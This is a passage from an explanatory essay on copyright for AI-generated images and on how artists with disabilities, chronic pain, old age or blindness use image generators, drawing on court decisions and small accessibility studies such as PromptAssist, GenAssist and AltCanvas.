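A Chinese court has accepted something close to Allen's argument. In 2023, the Beijing Internet Court held that a man who had made a picture of a young woman with Stable Diffusion was its author, and that someone else had infringed his copyright by using it. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary, the court reasoned that his choice of more than 150 prompts and his later adjustments reflected his personal expression. Most of these prompts were short phrases entered together, so their number can't be compared with Allen's 624 rounds.

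The decision does not bind other Chinese courts. In 2025, a court in Zhangjiagang refused to protect Midjourney pictures of a butterfly-shaped chair because the claimant could not show enough of a creative process behind them. An artist in China would be wise to keep a record of prompts and revisions, the kind of evidence that Allen withheld.

Japanese guidelines from 2024 list four factors: the amount and content of the instructions, the number of attempts, the selection among results, and any later changes by hand. The American approach gives no weight to the number of attempts and very little to choosing a single picture. But the Japanese guidelines also call for case-by-case decisions, so they do not guarantee a different result.

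India's best-known decision came from its copyright office. In 2020, the office registered *Suryast*, the picture that American officials later refused to register, and listed the software as co-author with the human applicant. It then gave notice that it intended to withdraw the registration.

### Randy Travis and artists who can only prompt

Some respondents to the American consultation argued that protecting generated works would help people with disabilities to create. The U.S. Copyright Office replied that its existing distinction between assistive use and generation already does so. Under that distinction, using AI as a tool to adapt or complete a person's own expression does not affect copyright. When someone uses AI to make the expressive choices, copyright covers only what a person added.

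The U.S. Copyright Office gives the example of the country singer Randy Travis, who has had limited speech since a stroke. Another singer, James Dupré, recorded the vocal for the song "Where That Came From". Under Travis's supervision, developers had built an AI model from a selection of his old recordings, and the production team used it to make Dupré's vocal sound like Travis. The phrasing, timing and dynamics remained Dupré's. The Office registered the recording because people had supplied the expression and the software had only changed the voice.

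This is a good example of assistive use, but it offers less to disabled visual artists than it seems, because it depended on someone else who could still sing. For a painter who can no longer hold a brush, the equivalent would be a friend painting the picture and software trained on the painter's earlier work redoing it in the painter's style. A painter who instead works alone and describes the picture aloud is in Allen's position.

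The Office says the distinction applies equally to disabled and non-disabled creators. Its wording does, but its effects are less equal. A person who can draw a rough outline may own whatever remains visible of it, while a person who can only speak may own nothing in the picture, however exact the description. Hours spent dictating or typing with the eyes make no legal difference, because effort does not count for anyone. The argument for the rule is that it is meant to identify who determined the expression, and that an exception for disabled artists would protect details no person had chosen. The objection is that officials most readily recognise drawing and pointing as ways of determining expression, and an artist who can only speak can no longer do either.

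An artist who can only prompt can still have copyright in parts of a work. Copyright can cover the words in a picture book or comic, and a creative arrangement of several pictures. It can also cover drawings or photographs that the artist made before the disability and uploaded, if they remain visible in the result. Spoken corrections to individual parts of a picture might one day qualify too, since the Office has said it may change its conclusion about prompts if they come to control expression well enough.

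Hiring a human assistant would raise a similar problem, because an assistant who does more than transcribe may be the legal author. But the assistant can sign the copyright over to the artist, and a generator has no copyright to sign over. The artist can still sell the generated picture but may be unable to stop other people from copying it. Allen says this has happened with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* on the online marketplace Etsy.

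Copyright doesn't decide whether the person is an artist. LeWitt's instructions would probably have given him a weak copyright claim to the exact lines on a particular wall, but museums still put his name beside them. Someone who dictates a picture and keeps correcting it until the important features are right has a fair claim to artistic authorship of those features, with or without a copyright registration. How many features they can claim depends on which controls they can physically operate.

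## Artists with limited movement, pain or fatigue, and older artists

Because image generators remove most of the handwork, they ought to help people whose bodies make drawing painful, exhausting or impossible. These people have different needs. An illustrator with a tremor may have the stamina to work all day but be unable to draw a steady line, while one with chronic fatigue may draw well but only for twenty minutes a day. Someone with a severe muscle disease may find both drawing and typing slow. Almost everything researchers know about how such artists use generators comes from interviews and small design studies. The largest study discussed here had 18 participants, so the findings are better evidence of what is possible than of what is typical.

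### What drawing does to the body

Drawing for a living can injure people who were healthy when they started. In ComicsAlliance's *When Comics Hurt*, the comic artist Jamie McKelvie expects to be able to draw for only another 15 years, and the graphic novelist Faith Erin Hicks mentions sore wrists after a full day of drawing. The problem is partly that pencils and styluses are often so thin that artists grip them too hard. A thicker pencil lets the hand relax a little. An adviser quoted in the article says that force, repetition and awkward postures over time generally cause wrist tendinitis, a painful condition of the tendons.

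Many artists push through pain, often towards lasting injury, because of deadlines and a romantic idea that artists should suffer, according to Publishers Weekly's introduction to an interview with Kriota Willberg about her book on pain-free cartooning.

It is harder to say how many artists get hurt. *The prevalence of performance-related musculoskeletal disorders in fine arts faculty students* (2020) notes that few studies cover visual artists. Its 197 students and academics averaged 5.2 on a scale of the physical strain of working postures, where 4 to 7 is medium risk. This score does not show how many of them had an injury.

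Surveys in comics and animation are larger, but they mostly cover hours and exhaustion. Lee, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Work Environment and Depressive Symptoms of Webtoon Writers*, surveyed 312 South Koreans who make webtoons, comics designed for screens. Respondents worked an average of 57.2 hours a week, compared with 41.4 for Korean workers in general, and rated their effort at 14.5 on a scale from 6 to 20, where 13 means "hard". Nearly half (47.7%) could rarely or never take time off when they wanted. Some respondents only write the stories, and all volunteered through a union or writers' groups. In a Korean report that probably draws on the same survey, summarised by the comics news site The Beat, 25.7% of respondents had taken a break because of health problems and 40.7% had kept working despite them.

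In Japan, 66% of 429 anime workers reported physical fatigue, according to Otaku USA's *Survey*. In another Japanese survey, reported in Business Labor Trend's article on animators' working conditions, *アニメーターの労働環境* (2021), 24.7% of anime workers had been injured in an accident at work. Of those asked about treatment, 65.0% had paid for it themselves. People often blamed the accidents on tiredness and lack of sleep. Because the survey figures cover accidents, they don't show how many workers had hand problems from drawing.

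The highest rates are among tattooists. *The Occupational Hazards of Tattoo Artists*, a review, includes a small Ohio study in which between 53% and 94% of tattooists, depending on the part of the body, had felt discomfort in the neck, shoulders, hands or back during the previous year. Tattooists lean over a customer while holding a machine, so their rates can't be used to estimate those of illustrators. There seems to be no reliable estimate of how many illustrators or comic artists have a strain injury, although long hours and working through pain are common.

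The Beat reports that 25% of 689 British comics creators surveyed for a 2026 report described themselves as disabled. Access is therefore about whether working artists can carry on, as well as whether new people can start.

Illness and injury limit drawing in different ways, and artists had remedies for some of these limits long before image generators. *A Brief History of Healthier Comic Making* (2025), itself a comic, follows an artist's recovery from repetitive strain and notes that artists have used angled drawing boards for centuries. The table compares some older remedies with what a generator might add. The last column is inferred from what each step of making a picture involves and is not a research finding.

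| Limit | What becomes hard | Help without a generator | What a generator might add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arthritis in the hand | Gripping and pressing for hours | Thicker pens, an angled board, breaks | A finished picture from a short sketch |
| Tremor | Fine, steady lines, as in inking | Line smoothing in drawing software | A clean line from a shaky drawing |
| Muscle weakness | Lifting the arm, holding any tool | Arm supports, lighter tools | A picture from words alone |
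| Fatigue | The total number of hours | Short sessions, longer deadlines | Fewer hours per picture |

A person with arthritis or a tremor can often still make a rough sketch. Even a bad five-minute sketch may give them much more control over the layout than a prompt would, and a stronger claim to American copyright.

The benefit for tired or injured artists also depends on whether they keep the time that a generator saves. When P2, the Chinese illustrator, worked faster, clients asked for more options. Webtoon makers may be in a similar position, since 58.5% of those surveyed by Lee and colleagues could rarely or never adjust the number of panels in an episode. If platforms ask for more panels because drawing is faster, artists may not get much rest for their wrists.

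### Matisse's scissors and Renoir's sculptor

Henri Matisse is the best-known example of an artist who changed his method as his physical abilities changed. In 1941, aged 71, he had an operation for intestinal cancer that left him weak, and he spent much of the rest of his life in bed or in a wheelchair. Over the next few years he painted less and worked more in cut paper. Assistants brushed gouache, an opaque water-based paint, onto sheets of paper in colours he chose. Matisse cut shapes from the sheets with scissors, and the assistants pinned the shapes to the wall and moved them until he was satisfied. The results include the book *Jazz* (1947) and *The Snail* (1953), which is nearly three metres square.

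Matisse had used cut paper before his illness, moving pieces around in the early 1930s to plan a mural for the American collector Albert Barnes. After his operation, cut paper became his main way of making finished work, partly because he could do it sitting down.

Matisse's cut-outs are good evidence that an artist can delegate the reaching, standing and brushing and still decide how the picture looks. They are weaker evidence that an artist can do the same by prompting, because Matisse cut every contour himself and made most of his decisions about shape while cutting. His nearest equivalent today would be an artist who draws the outlines and lets software fill them in.

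Auguste Renoir handed over more of the work to others. Rheumatoid arthritis had badly deformed his hands, but he kept painting with a brush that other people placed between his fingers. From 1913 he also made sculpture by directing a younger artist, Richard Guino, who did the modelling. Guino later claimed a share of the authorship, and in 1973 France's highest court for civil cases upheld a ruling that he was a co-author. Nobody made such a claim about the paintings, for which Renoir had applied the paint himself.

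### How ten disabled artists and makers work

For *Painting with Cameras and Drawing with Text* (2024), Bennett, Shelby and colleagues interviewed ten disabled creatives in the United States for 90 minutes each. Each participant described two or three projects from start to finish. Their work included painting, film, leatherwork and audio engineering, and their disabilities included chronic illness, limited movement, deafness and blindness.

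The researchers worked at Google, which makes image generators, and recruited participants through referrals and a list of people willing to hear about Google's research. They chose some people who used generative AI and some who did not, so the size of each group does not show how common its use is. They also say the sample is not representative, with more blind, female and white participants than others.

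| Use of AI in or around creative work | Participants |
|---|---|
| None | Meredith Clark, Michelle Miles |
| Writing messages only | Jules Dameron |
| References and ideas only | Luda Gogolushko, Jennifer Justice, Sheri Lawson, Oliver Stabbe |
| Part of the work itself | M Eilo, Jason Meddaugh, Danielle Montour |

Seven of the ten artists kept generative AI out of their finished work. The other three are not typical users of image generators, because Meddaugh works with sound, Eilo trains software to recognise images, and Montour, who is blind, makes generated images that she can feel.

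Eilo, who has a long-term memory disability, made an installation called *Prosthetic Memory*. Visitors turn the pages of Eilo's notebooks, and software that recognises the page plays a matching video diary. Training the software required many pictures. The normal method is to travel around taking photographs, which Eilo could not physically do, so Eilo and a software developer built a system to produce synthetic data, meaning computer-made pictures that stand in for photographs.

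Eilo called this the biggest part of the project's accessibility. It shows that software can replace travelling and carrying equipment, physical demands that discussions of drawing tend to overlook. But ordinary 3D software can also produce synthetic data without an image generator, and the pictures were only training material. Eilo also needed a collaborator who could program, and many artists could not find or afford one.

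Justice, a surrealist painter, uses Midjourney to make reference pictures. She used to search the web, mentally combine what she found, make preparatory drawings, and then paint. Now she can ask for a ghost town in the American Southwest with false-fronted buildings and tumbleweed, then ask to see it at night. She says this is quicker than a web search and gives more specific results, advantages that could apply to any painter. It may well save her some effort in preparation, but she still does the same physical work when she paints.

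Clark, who makes leather goods and has repetitive stress injuries, reduced the strain of an order for 100 bookmarks without using AI. Clark timed how long one bookmark took with individual letter stamps, multiplied by 100, and ordered a single custom stamp of the whole layout. Clark then worked in batches, perhaps ten at a time, and limited the time spent hammering or pulling the same lever. The stamp was worth the extra cost because every bookmark had the same design. An illustrator who draws something new for each job has fewer chances to save labor this way, but can also limit the time spent on one movement.

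Miles's hand began to weaken in early college, and how well she can write depends partly on how cold it is. Loading a film camera takes a lot of dexterity, so for the short film *i can't write* she wrote with a marker pen directly on film leader, the strip at the start or end of a reel. The ink smudged, and the writing became illegible when she scanned the strip frame by frame, which suited the title. A generator could have given her neat lettering, but the film would have lost its subject, her difficulty with writing. For other films she fixed a camera above a petri dish and recorded paints slowly mixing.

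Clark and Eilo also set up their workplaces so they could rest, with stools in Clark's study and a bed in Eilo's. Such adaptations are cheap and ordinary, and leaving them out of a comparison makes generators look more necessary than they are. Some participants also wanted to keep control of their creative decisions. Stabbe, who used a chatbot to help choose wood for a wedding gift, told Bennett and colleagues, "I definitely do not use AI to make decisions for me." There is a separate dispute over whether disabled artists' needs justify the tools at all.

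### Getting a prompt into the software

Writing a prompt doesn't require the fine movements of drawing, but someone still has to enter it. Assistive technology (equipment or software that lets a disabled person do a task) can make this possible, though it may still be slow. Atieh Taheri, a researcher with spinal muscular atrophy, a genetic disease that weakens the muscles, types with her thumb on a touchpad at an average of 13 words a minute. *Breaking Barriers to Creative Expression* (Taheri, Izadi and colleagues, 2023) describes PromptAssist, a prototype that reduces the typing needed.

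PromptAssist builds a prompt in stages. The user chooses a setting, then the subjects, then perhaps some actions. A language model suggests complete scenes that fit these choices, and the user picks one, edits it or asks for more. The last stage adds a style. At any point the user can type text or click on a suggestion.

In the researchers' example, the user chose a park, a tree and a bench, picked a suggested scene, and added "oil painting". The resulting prompt describes a young man in a green pullover sitting on a bench near a small tree. Selecting its 98 characters one at a time would take about 98 selections. Picking the suggestions takes about five, plus a few to move between pages.

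The saving comes at a price in control. Suppose that each of the five choices came from a list of ten. On the rough measure used earlier for prompts and sketches, they would convey:

5 × log₂(10) ≈ 17 bits

Writing the same 20 words freely would convey about 200 bits, at roughly 10 bits a word. The user chose the bench and the tree, but the language model suggested the man and the pullover. This matters little if the user wanted a quiet scene in a park and would have changed anything that looked wrong, but it matters a lot if they had a particular person in mind and accepted the young man because describing someone else would have taken too long.

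Taheri and colleagues recognised this tension, and also worried that onlookers would credit the software with a disabled person's ideas. They therefore showed users every suggestion before it reached the image generator, so that users could accept, change or reject it.

Only the team tested the prototype. Four of its five members have a motor disability, and four members attended each session. Two members, Izadi and Shriram, had joined through a disability group at work and had no research background. The team first tried an image generator with only a text box and a button. Shriram found long prompts hard to type, and the group wanted keyboard shortcuts and a way to cancel a slow request.

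The first version of PromptAssist was too rigid. It made users follow a fixed order and offered only three to five suggestions at each stage, whereas Izadi wanted to start from his own idea and build on it. The team then let users skip stages, added more suggestions and made every button work from the keyboard. All the testers found the new version easier, but they had helped design it. The researchers did not report how much time or effort it saved, or compare it with another aid.

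Some features the testers wanted in 2023 are now normal. Izadi hoped to edit pictures with plain instructions, which the leading generators now accept, and many systems expand short prompts automatically. Unlike much of this automatic rewriting, PromptAssist showed the added details before making the picture. Someone who types slowly could find it easier to delete an unwanted pullover from a suggested sentence than to notice it in the finished picture and write a correction.

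### How long ten prompts take

An illustrative calculation shows how much input speed can matter. Suppose a prompt has 180 characters, roughly two sentences, and the artist can enter 10 characters a minute:

180 / 10 = 18 minutes

At 2 words a minute, a 36-word prompt takes 18 minutes to enter. Ten prompts of that length take three hours, not counting the time to look at the pictures. Researchers usually count five characters, including spaces, as a word.

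A few people do type that slowly. Someone who can reliably make only one movement may type with a switch, pressing it when the software, which highlights groups of letters in turn, reaches the right one. Stephen Hawking, who worked a switch with his cheek, was down to one or two words a minute by 2011. At that speed, the prompt would have taken him 18 to 36 minutes.

Typing by eye gaze is usually faster. A camera tracks where users look on an on-screen keyboard, and they select a key by looking at it for a set time, called the dwell time. In *Fast Gaze Typing with an Adjustable Dwell Time* (2009), Majaranta, Ahola and Špakov let beginners shorten the dwell time as they improved. Their average speed rose from 6.9 words a minute in the first session to 19.9 in the tenth.

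In *Comparing Speech and Keyboard Text Entry for Short Messages in Two Languages on Touchscreen Phones* (2018), Ruan, Wobbrock and colleagues measured English dictation at 153 words a minute, about three times the speed of typing on the same phones.

| Way of entering the prompt | Words a minute | One prompt | Ten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative slow rate | 2 | 18 minutes | 3 hours |
| Eye gaze, beginners' first session | 6.9 | 5.2 minutes | 52 minutes |
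| One thumb on a touchpad | 13 | 2.8 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Eye gaze, tenth session | 19.9 | 1.8 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Speech | 153 | 14 seconds | 2.4 minutes |

These rates come from different people doing different tasks, and the touchpad figure describes one person. The gaze and speech rates were measured in laboratory tests, and an artist with unsteady eye movements, a tired neck or unclear speech may be much slower. But practice with gaze typing cut the time for ten prompts by about two thirds, so a study that tests disabled artists on their first day with new equipment could badly underestimate what they can do.

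Most corrections are also shorter than a full prompt. "Add a green visor and armbands" has 30 characters and takes three minutes at the illustrative rate. OpenAI advises repeating the list of things to preserve with every edit, which would take up much of the time saved unless the artist's software can paste a stored phrase. A generator that reliably left the rest of the picture alone would help a switch user more than almost anyone else.

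Dictating prompts may well suit an illustrator with arthritis or a strain injury. It helps less when a condition affects both the hands and the voice, as motor neurone disease and cerebral palsy often do. Speech recognition makes more mistakes with unusual speech, although specialised products exist, and the artist may need the keyboard to correct those mistakes. Speech input also doesn't help someone like Dameron, a Deaf film and theatre director whose first language is American Sign Language. He told Bennett and colleagues that writing in English could be stressful and that he used ChatGPT to get his point across.

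Entry time also doesn't directly measure fatigue. Three hours of gaze typing is far less than Richmond spent on the Marlin poster, but it may be just as tiring for the person doing it. An artist who cannot draw at all has no drawing time to compare with entry time, and may find an afternoon spent on ten prompts slow but still worthwhile.

### Saving energy for the picture

Artists with little energy can also use AI for business tasks while still making their pictures themselves. Hayward, Vincenzi and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Disabled Visual Artists Use GenAI Tools for Business Administration Tasks?*, interviewed five people, four in Britain and one in the United States. Their disabilities included fibromyalgia, which causes widespread pain and fatigue, as well as epilepsy, deafness, autism and a connective tissue disorder. Those who used generative AI mostly asked chatbots for help with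 writing, planning, marketing and CVs.

The participant with fibromyalgia, a textile artist and digital painter, explained the benefit with "spoon theory", a common way of describing chronic illness. A person starts each day with a limited number of spoons, which stand for energy, and every task uses some up. If a chatbot makes an application less tiring, the artist can do more that day without being drained. Another participant liked having large jobs broken into "bite size chunks".

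This may be among the least disruptive uses of AI for an artist, because the artist still conceives and makes the work. The administrative steps of the Marlin job needed little hand control, but for someone with limited energy, an hour spent on invoices can mean an hour less for drawing. Nobody measured whether the participants drew more as a result. The study had only five participants, who disagreed about the tools, so it can identify a plausible benefit but not its size.

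Participants described both practical and ethical obstacles. The textile artist found $30 a month excessive, and said a partner paid for five accounts because each had a usage limit. One participant would not use generative AI because developers had trained it on other artists' work without consent, and called this "art theft". The filmmaker feared losing a personal voice in funding proposals. One participant found Canva's design tool convoluted, and another found the fast-moving text in Perplexity, an AI search engine, overwhelming.

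Hayward and colleagues also report that the tools work poorly with eye tracking and switches. That would be a serious failing, since saving a few keystrokes matters most to people who use these devices. But none of the five participants' listed disabilities obviously requires such equipment, so the complaint may not come from direct experience. It needs testing with people who depend on these devices.

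### Professionals who keep working into old age

There is very little research on whether image generators help older artists, though they may be useful to people who have arthritis, tremor, fatigue and weaker sight together. What older people want from a generator also depends on their experience with art. An 80-year-old painter with a settled style wants to continue working in it, and would probably judge a generator by whether the result looks like her own work. Someone who takes up art in retirement has no established style to preserve and may mainly want an enjoyable pastime.

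Some famous artists have taken up new technology late in life. David Hockney began drawing on an iPad in 2010, in his seventies. The screen is light, the colours need no mixing, and he can work in bed, but he still makes every mark by hand. Harold Cohen came closer to directing a machine. He began developing AARON, a program that draws by following rules, in the early 1970s, and in his eighties he was colouring its drawings with his fingers on a large touch screen.

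Neither case shows what a current image generator can do for an ageing professional. Cohen wrote AARON's rules himself, which gave him a kind of control that someone typing into ChatGPT doesn't have. No published study seems to follow older professional artists who turn to image generators because drawing has become difficult. Such artists might benefit from training a model on their work from earlier decades, as the tattooists did with their own designs, but nobody appears to have tested this with older people.

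### Older people in drawing classes

Research on older amateurs has only just begun, and most of it concerns robots. For *Human-Robot Co-Creativity*, Bossema, Ben Allouch and colleagues (2023) searched six databases for studies of people and robots making creative work together. They kept 27 of the 827 results. These studies included children, adults, designers and artists, but no older adults.

The team then ran its own course in the Netherlands, described in *LLM-enhanced Interactions in Human-Robot Collaborative Drawing with Older Adults* (Bossema, Ben Allouch and colleagues, 2025). The course had eight weekly sessions for 18 people aged 65 and over, 16 of them women. All lived independently and had taken drawing courses before, and four had mild cognitive impairment. They first drew in pairs, and in later weeks drew with small vibrating robots, wheeled robots, and a robot arm that mirrored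 or extended their strokes.

In the last three sessions, the researchers connected the arm to GPT-4o, which could interpret pictures of the drawings. In the seventh week, participants showed the robot a collage, and it described the work aloud and made suggestions. It also offered to generate an image with OpenAI's DALL·E 3 or add a drawing of its own. In the eighth week, participants could ask it anything about their work.

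Participants preferred this talking robot to the earlier ones, some of which had frustrated them by taking control away. One enjoyed taking turns with a robot but said, "It's not like I'm making something for myself". They liked to draw, consult the robot when they chose, and decide which of its suggestions to use. The researchers call this the role of a curator. It is very different from choosing among finished pictures, because the participants were still drawing, and five of them were more interested in the robot's conversation than in its ability to draw. Two wanted it to teach them, for instance how to draw depth step by step.

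The robot's advice often missed what a drawing meant to its maker. One woman had been thinking of speed and frozen time, but the robot responded only to the objects it recognised. Seven participants said that anything a robot added should fit their own goal and style. Professional artists in earlier studies wanted much the same from generators.

The course provides little evidence about physical limits. The researchers did not select people who had trouble drawing, though one participant remarked that a robot assistant could help people unable to do such tasks themselves. The DALL·E images were a small part of one session, and the results do not separate reactions to them from reactions to the conversation. The group was small and mostly female, and Bossema and colleagues warn that the novelty of the robots may have influenced participants' preferences.

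How older beginners learn could matter as much as their physical abilities. *Human-Machine Co-Creativity with Older Adults* (Bossema, Saunders and Ben Allouch, 2023), a plan for the course, cites research suggesting that older people are more likely than younger ones to avoid trial and error and rely on what they already know. Most of the artists interviewed by Liu, Kwan and colleagues learned to use image generators by trial and error. An older beginner may therefore do better with a teacher or a plain-language tutorial than by experimenting with prompts, although knowledge of painting, photography or fashion would help with writing prompts at any age.

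### Therapy and the missing trials

Arguments about older people often mention health. The 2023 review by Bossema and colleagues cites a World Health Organization report covering 900 studies, which concluded that creative activities can improve well-being and help to slow physical and cognitive decline. These activities, which include drawing, dancing, crafts and making music, involve moving, practising and often meeting other people. Someone who generates pictures alone at a screen may get only some of this. Claiming the same health benefits for prompting would be a mistake until somebody tests it.

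Therapy also has different aims from professional work. An illustrator may be glad to skip three hours of inking, but for a person recovering from a stroke, moving the hand may be the reason to draw. A patient who cannot hold a pencil can't do that exercise, and directing a picture may be the only way to take part. In one project in the review, by Shaik and colleagues, disabled children gave spoken directions to a robot arm, which changed its sketches in response. The review included no comparable project with older patients.

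No randomised trial appears to have tested whether image generators reduce pain or fatigue for disabled artists, or help older professionals keep working. Because these groups are small and varied, a sensible trial would have each artist work both with and without a generator, in random order, keeping their usual adaptations throughout. It would need about 8 / 0.5² = 32 artists to have an 80% chance of detecting an average change equal to half the standard deviation of the artists' individual changes. It should record hours worked and pain on the following day, and ask the artists whether the finished picture had the features they cared about. Artists who use gaze or switch controls would need several weeks of practice first.

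## Blind and low-vision artists

A blind artist can dictate a prompt as easily as a sighted one, but judging the results is harder. When the generator returns four pictures, the artist has to choose one, notice what is wrong with it and ask for a correction, perhaps without being able to see any of them.

Many people who are legally blind have some sight. An artist with low vision may be able to enlarge a generated picture and inspect it, while someone who is totally blind needs a description or a version they can touch. Studies of blind and low-vision artists are small, often combine the two groups, and mostly tested models from 2023 and 2024.

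### Six blind artists and Midjourney

For *Exploring Use and Perceptions of Generative AI Art Tools by Blind Artists*, Raman and Brady (2024) interviewed six artists, who already had ways of working that suited their sight. One was a totally blind potter and sculptor who worked in clay. The other five were legally blind. Participant F1 drew on an iPad because the backlit screen has no shadows and she could zoom in. F2, a graphic designer who had gradually lost much of her sight, used Photoshop to clean up pictures for sale.

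None of the artists had used Midjourney. They suggested prompts, and a sighted researcher entered them and described the pictures on request, so the artists were partly reacting to the researcher's descriptions.

The potter, M1, described a mask he had already made, shaped like a hand with a face on the back and a ring on each finger. Braille letters on the rings spelled "dream". Midjourney's pictures did not resemble his mask and lacked the braille. F4, a mixed-media artist, asked for a guide dog and its handler walking among the stars, and got an ordinary dog with the wrong kind of leash. Today she could supply a photograph of the right equipment as a reference image, but she would still need a way to check that the generator had copied it.

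The artists saw uses for the software. F3, a painter, got ideas for new pieces from the pictures. F2 thought she might use a generator instead of Photoshop to clean up her work if Photoshop became too difficult as her sight got worse. M1 was more interested in having AI evaluate pots he had already made. He considered the idea the creative part and the generator's work more technical.

Two artists, F1 and F2, resented comparisons with AI. People often assumed that F1 had generated her pictures, even though she had posted time-lapse videos of herself drawing them. Nearly all the others were unconcerned because they thought their work was too distinctive to be mistaken for a generator's. Several artists objected that they could not tell how their words led to a particular picture, and some feared that generators would spread stereotypes about blindness.

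### GenAssist: comparing pictures through descriptions

*GenAssist* (Huh, Peng and Pavel, 2023) began with a study of what blind creators want to know about generated pictures. Eight people made pictures with Midjourney and asked the researchers 89 questions about them. Of these, 51 were about whether a picture followed the prompt and 34 were about how pictures compared. The participants found it tiring to ask the same questions about four pictures and remember all the answers.

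Some also had trouble writing prompts because they did not know the names of visual styles or what kind of picture usually accompanies a news article. Only two of the eight specified a style, so the generator set the style for the other six. Physical features may be easier to describe than styles. For an art project reported by Artnet News, the blind researcher Brandon Biggs asked for a heavy, hairless animal with a long trunk, large ears and long tusks, and Midjourney produced eight elephant-like creatures.

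GenAssist asks many of the visual questions automatically. In the researchers' example, a blogger wants a picture of a young chef cooking dinner for his parents:

1. GPT-4, a language model, turns the prompt into questions, such as how old the chef is and whether his parents are present.
2. BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images, answers each one for all four pictures.
3. BLIP-2 and other software report details that the prompt left open, including objects, colours, lighting and whether the picture is a photograph or a cartoon.
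4. GPT-4 summarises the similarities and differences. The blogger can read the summary, then look up individual answers in a table that works with a screen reader, software that reads a screen aloud.

The chef in one picture looked too old. The only photograph did not show the parents, but the blogger ranked it first because it suited the article and the blog's black-and-white design.

Huh and colleagues checked the answers for 80 generated pictures:

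| Information | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Main colours | 99.1% |
| Setting | 97.5% |
| Whether the picture followed the prompt | 92.8% |
| Emotion | 87.5% |
| Objects | 82.9% |
| Medium, such as photograph or cartoon | 82.8% |
| Perspective | 71.8% |

An accuracy of 92.8% is less reassuring when the user needs many answers. Four questions about each of four pictures require 16 answers. If errors were independent, the chance that all 16 were right would be:

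0.928¹⁶ ≈ 0.30, or 30%

Errors are probably more common in difficult pictures, so the true figure may be higher. GenAssist was also poor at finding flaws. It reported drawing errors in only five of the 80 pictures and was right about three. A sighted describer noticed faulty fingers or clothing throughout one set of four.

Twelve blind creators compared GenAssist with a simpler interface that offered short captions, lists of objects and a way to ask questions. On a scale where 1 was best and 7 worst, they rated their satisfaction with their chosen picture at 3.17 with GenAssist and 5.00 without it. Five people revised their prompts with GenAssist, and nobody did with the simpler interface. One of the five, P10, had asked for a distracted woman in a kitchen where the food was smoking. P10 learned from the description that the woman was smoking instead, and changed the word to "smoldered".

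In the next set, P10 wanted the woman to look stressed and rejected a picture because GenAssist described her as happy. Her expression was neutral. Participants sometimes caught errors when two answers conflicted, as when one described a woman as walking and another described her as dancing, but nothing contradicted "happy". The satisfaction ratings have a similar weakness, because a wrong but reassuring description could make someone more satisfied with a picture.

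### AltCanvas: building a scene from tiles

GenAssist helps people choose among finished pictures but does not let them move anything within one. AltCanvas (Lee, Kohga and colleagues, 2024) generates objects one at a time and lets the user arrange them. Fourteen blind or low-vision people took part in its development. Five gave interviews, six tried early versions and eight tested the final one, and five of the fourteen took part in two of these stages.

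The five interviewees already made pictures without such a tool. P3 had used a physical grid to position images for a holiday card, then worked with a sighted person to prepare the file. P5 made pictures by writing code for SVG, a format that stores a drawing as shapes and coordinates, and had learned that 50 units made half an inch. P5's sighted spouse could say whether something needed moving. Without that help, P5 had to keep printing raised versions to check the picture by touch.

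To make a picture with AltCanvas, the user starts on a single tile, presses Enter and says, for example, "Create an image of a dog." The generator makes only the dog, and AltCanvas removes its background, places it in the centre of the canvas and reads out a description. Eight empty tiles then appear around the dog's tile. The user can move to the tile on the right with the arrow keys and ask for a tree there.

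The tiles show which object is to the left of or above another, but not their sizes or the distance between them, which sounds and speech convey instead. When the user enlarges an object, a tone rises in pitch. A thump marks the edge of the canvas, and a voice warns when objects overlap. A "radar scan" gives the distance to nearby objects. The user can also ask questions about the image, such as what shape a dog's tail is.

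AltCanvas stores each object's coordinates, so it doesn't need a model to infer them from the picture, and errors about layout are less likely. The user still depends on a model's description to know what each object looks like. An optional last step uses Stable Diffusion to add a background and blend the objects into one scene, which could presumably change details the user had already checked.

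The eight people who tested AltCanvas took an average of 10.4 minutes to arrange a dog, a bowl and a clock, and 21.5 minutes for a scene with five objects. They rated the tool 6.5 out of 7 for how easy it was to understand, but only 4.8 for how easy it was to generate images. One tester, P5, complained of having less creative control than when writing SVG code. AltCanvas may therefore help newcomers who cannot write SVG code more than people who already write it well.

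Lee and colleagues later mailed raised prints of the pictures to the eight testers. Five replied, and all of them said the prints matched what they had imagined. One tester, P3, called the placement almost exact. This is better evidence than satisfaction with a spoken description, because the testers could feel the layout. It is still limited, because the prints came with written descriptions and three testers did not reply.

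### Danielle Montour's embossed dog

Bennett and colleagues interviewed ten disabled creatives, including Danielle Montour, who works with pictures she can touch. At school, teachers steered her to the pottery wheel. She learned that blind people could draw only at 19, when an art teacher, Ann Cunningham, insisted on it. Montour now trains teachers so that blind children can discover drawing earlier.

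Montour asked two chatbots, ChatGPT and Google's Bard, for an SVG picture of a dog made of geometric shapes. She had learned to specify a much larger canvas than a sighted person might choose, so the parts would be far enough apart to feel. She also asked for a red tail, blue eyes and yellow ears, because her embosser, a printer that makes raised dots, turns stronger colours into higher dots.

She embossed the result and felt it to find the parts she liked. The chatbots had explained their choices, such as hexagons for the ears and a spiral for the tail, so she could compare each explanation with the shape under her fingers. The first dog wasn't perfect, but it gave her something to work from. When she didn't want to emboss a picture, she checked it with a screen reader add-on and Be My AI, an app that describes images.

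Her method let her check the AI descriptions by touch and taught her how the chatbots built a picture. It works much better for simple shapes than for a painting with subtle colour, because raised dots can convey an outline but not the mood of evening light. Screen readers can also read SVG code, so someone who understands the format can find the ear's coordinates and change them. Language models can now draw well with code, as GPT-6 Astra did in the test by Hu and colleagues.

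### When one model describes another's picture

An artist who cannot see or touch the result often has to use one model to make the picture and another to describe it. In *Playing telephone with generative models*, Elavsky and Bearfield (2025) showed how information can get lost between the two. They asked a model to describe a chart about wage theft, had a fresh session draw a new chart from the description, and then repeated both steps. The original bars hung downwards to suggest loss, but the models missed this and drew them upwards. ChatGPT also changed a value of "more than 19" to 19.1.

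This demonstration used only one chart, so it does not measure how often such errors occur. Elavsky and Bearfield also used ChatGPT for one step and Claude for the other, and the failures were much the same, so a second company's model may not provide an independent check. They call the user's position "compelled reliance". Trusting a model that is usually right works better than constantly doubting it, but it leaves the user with little protection when the model is wrong.

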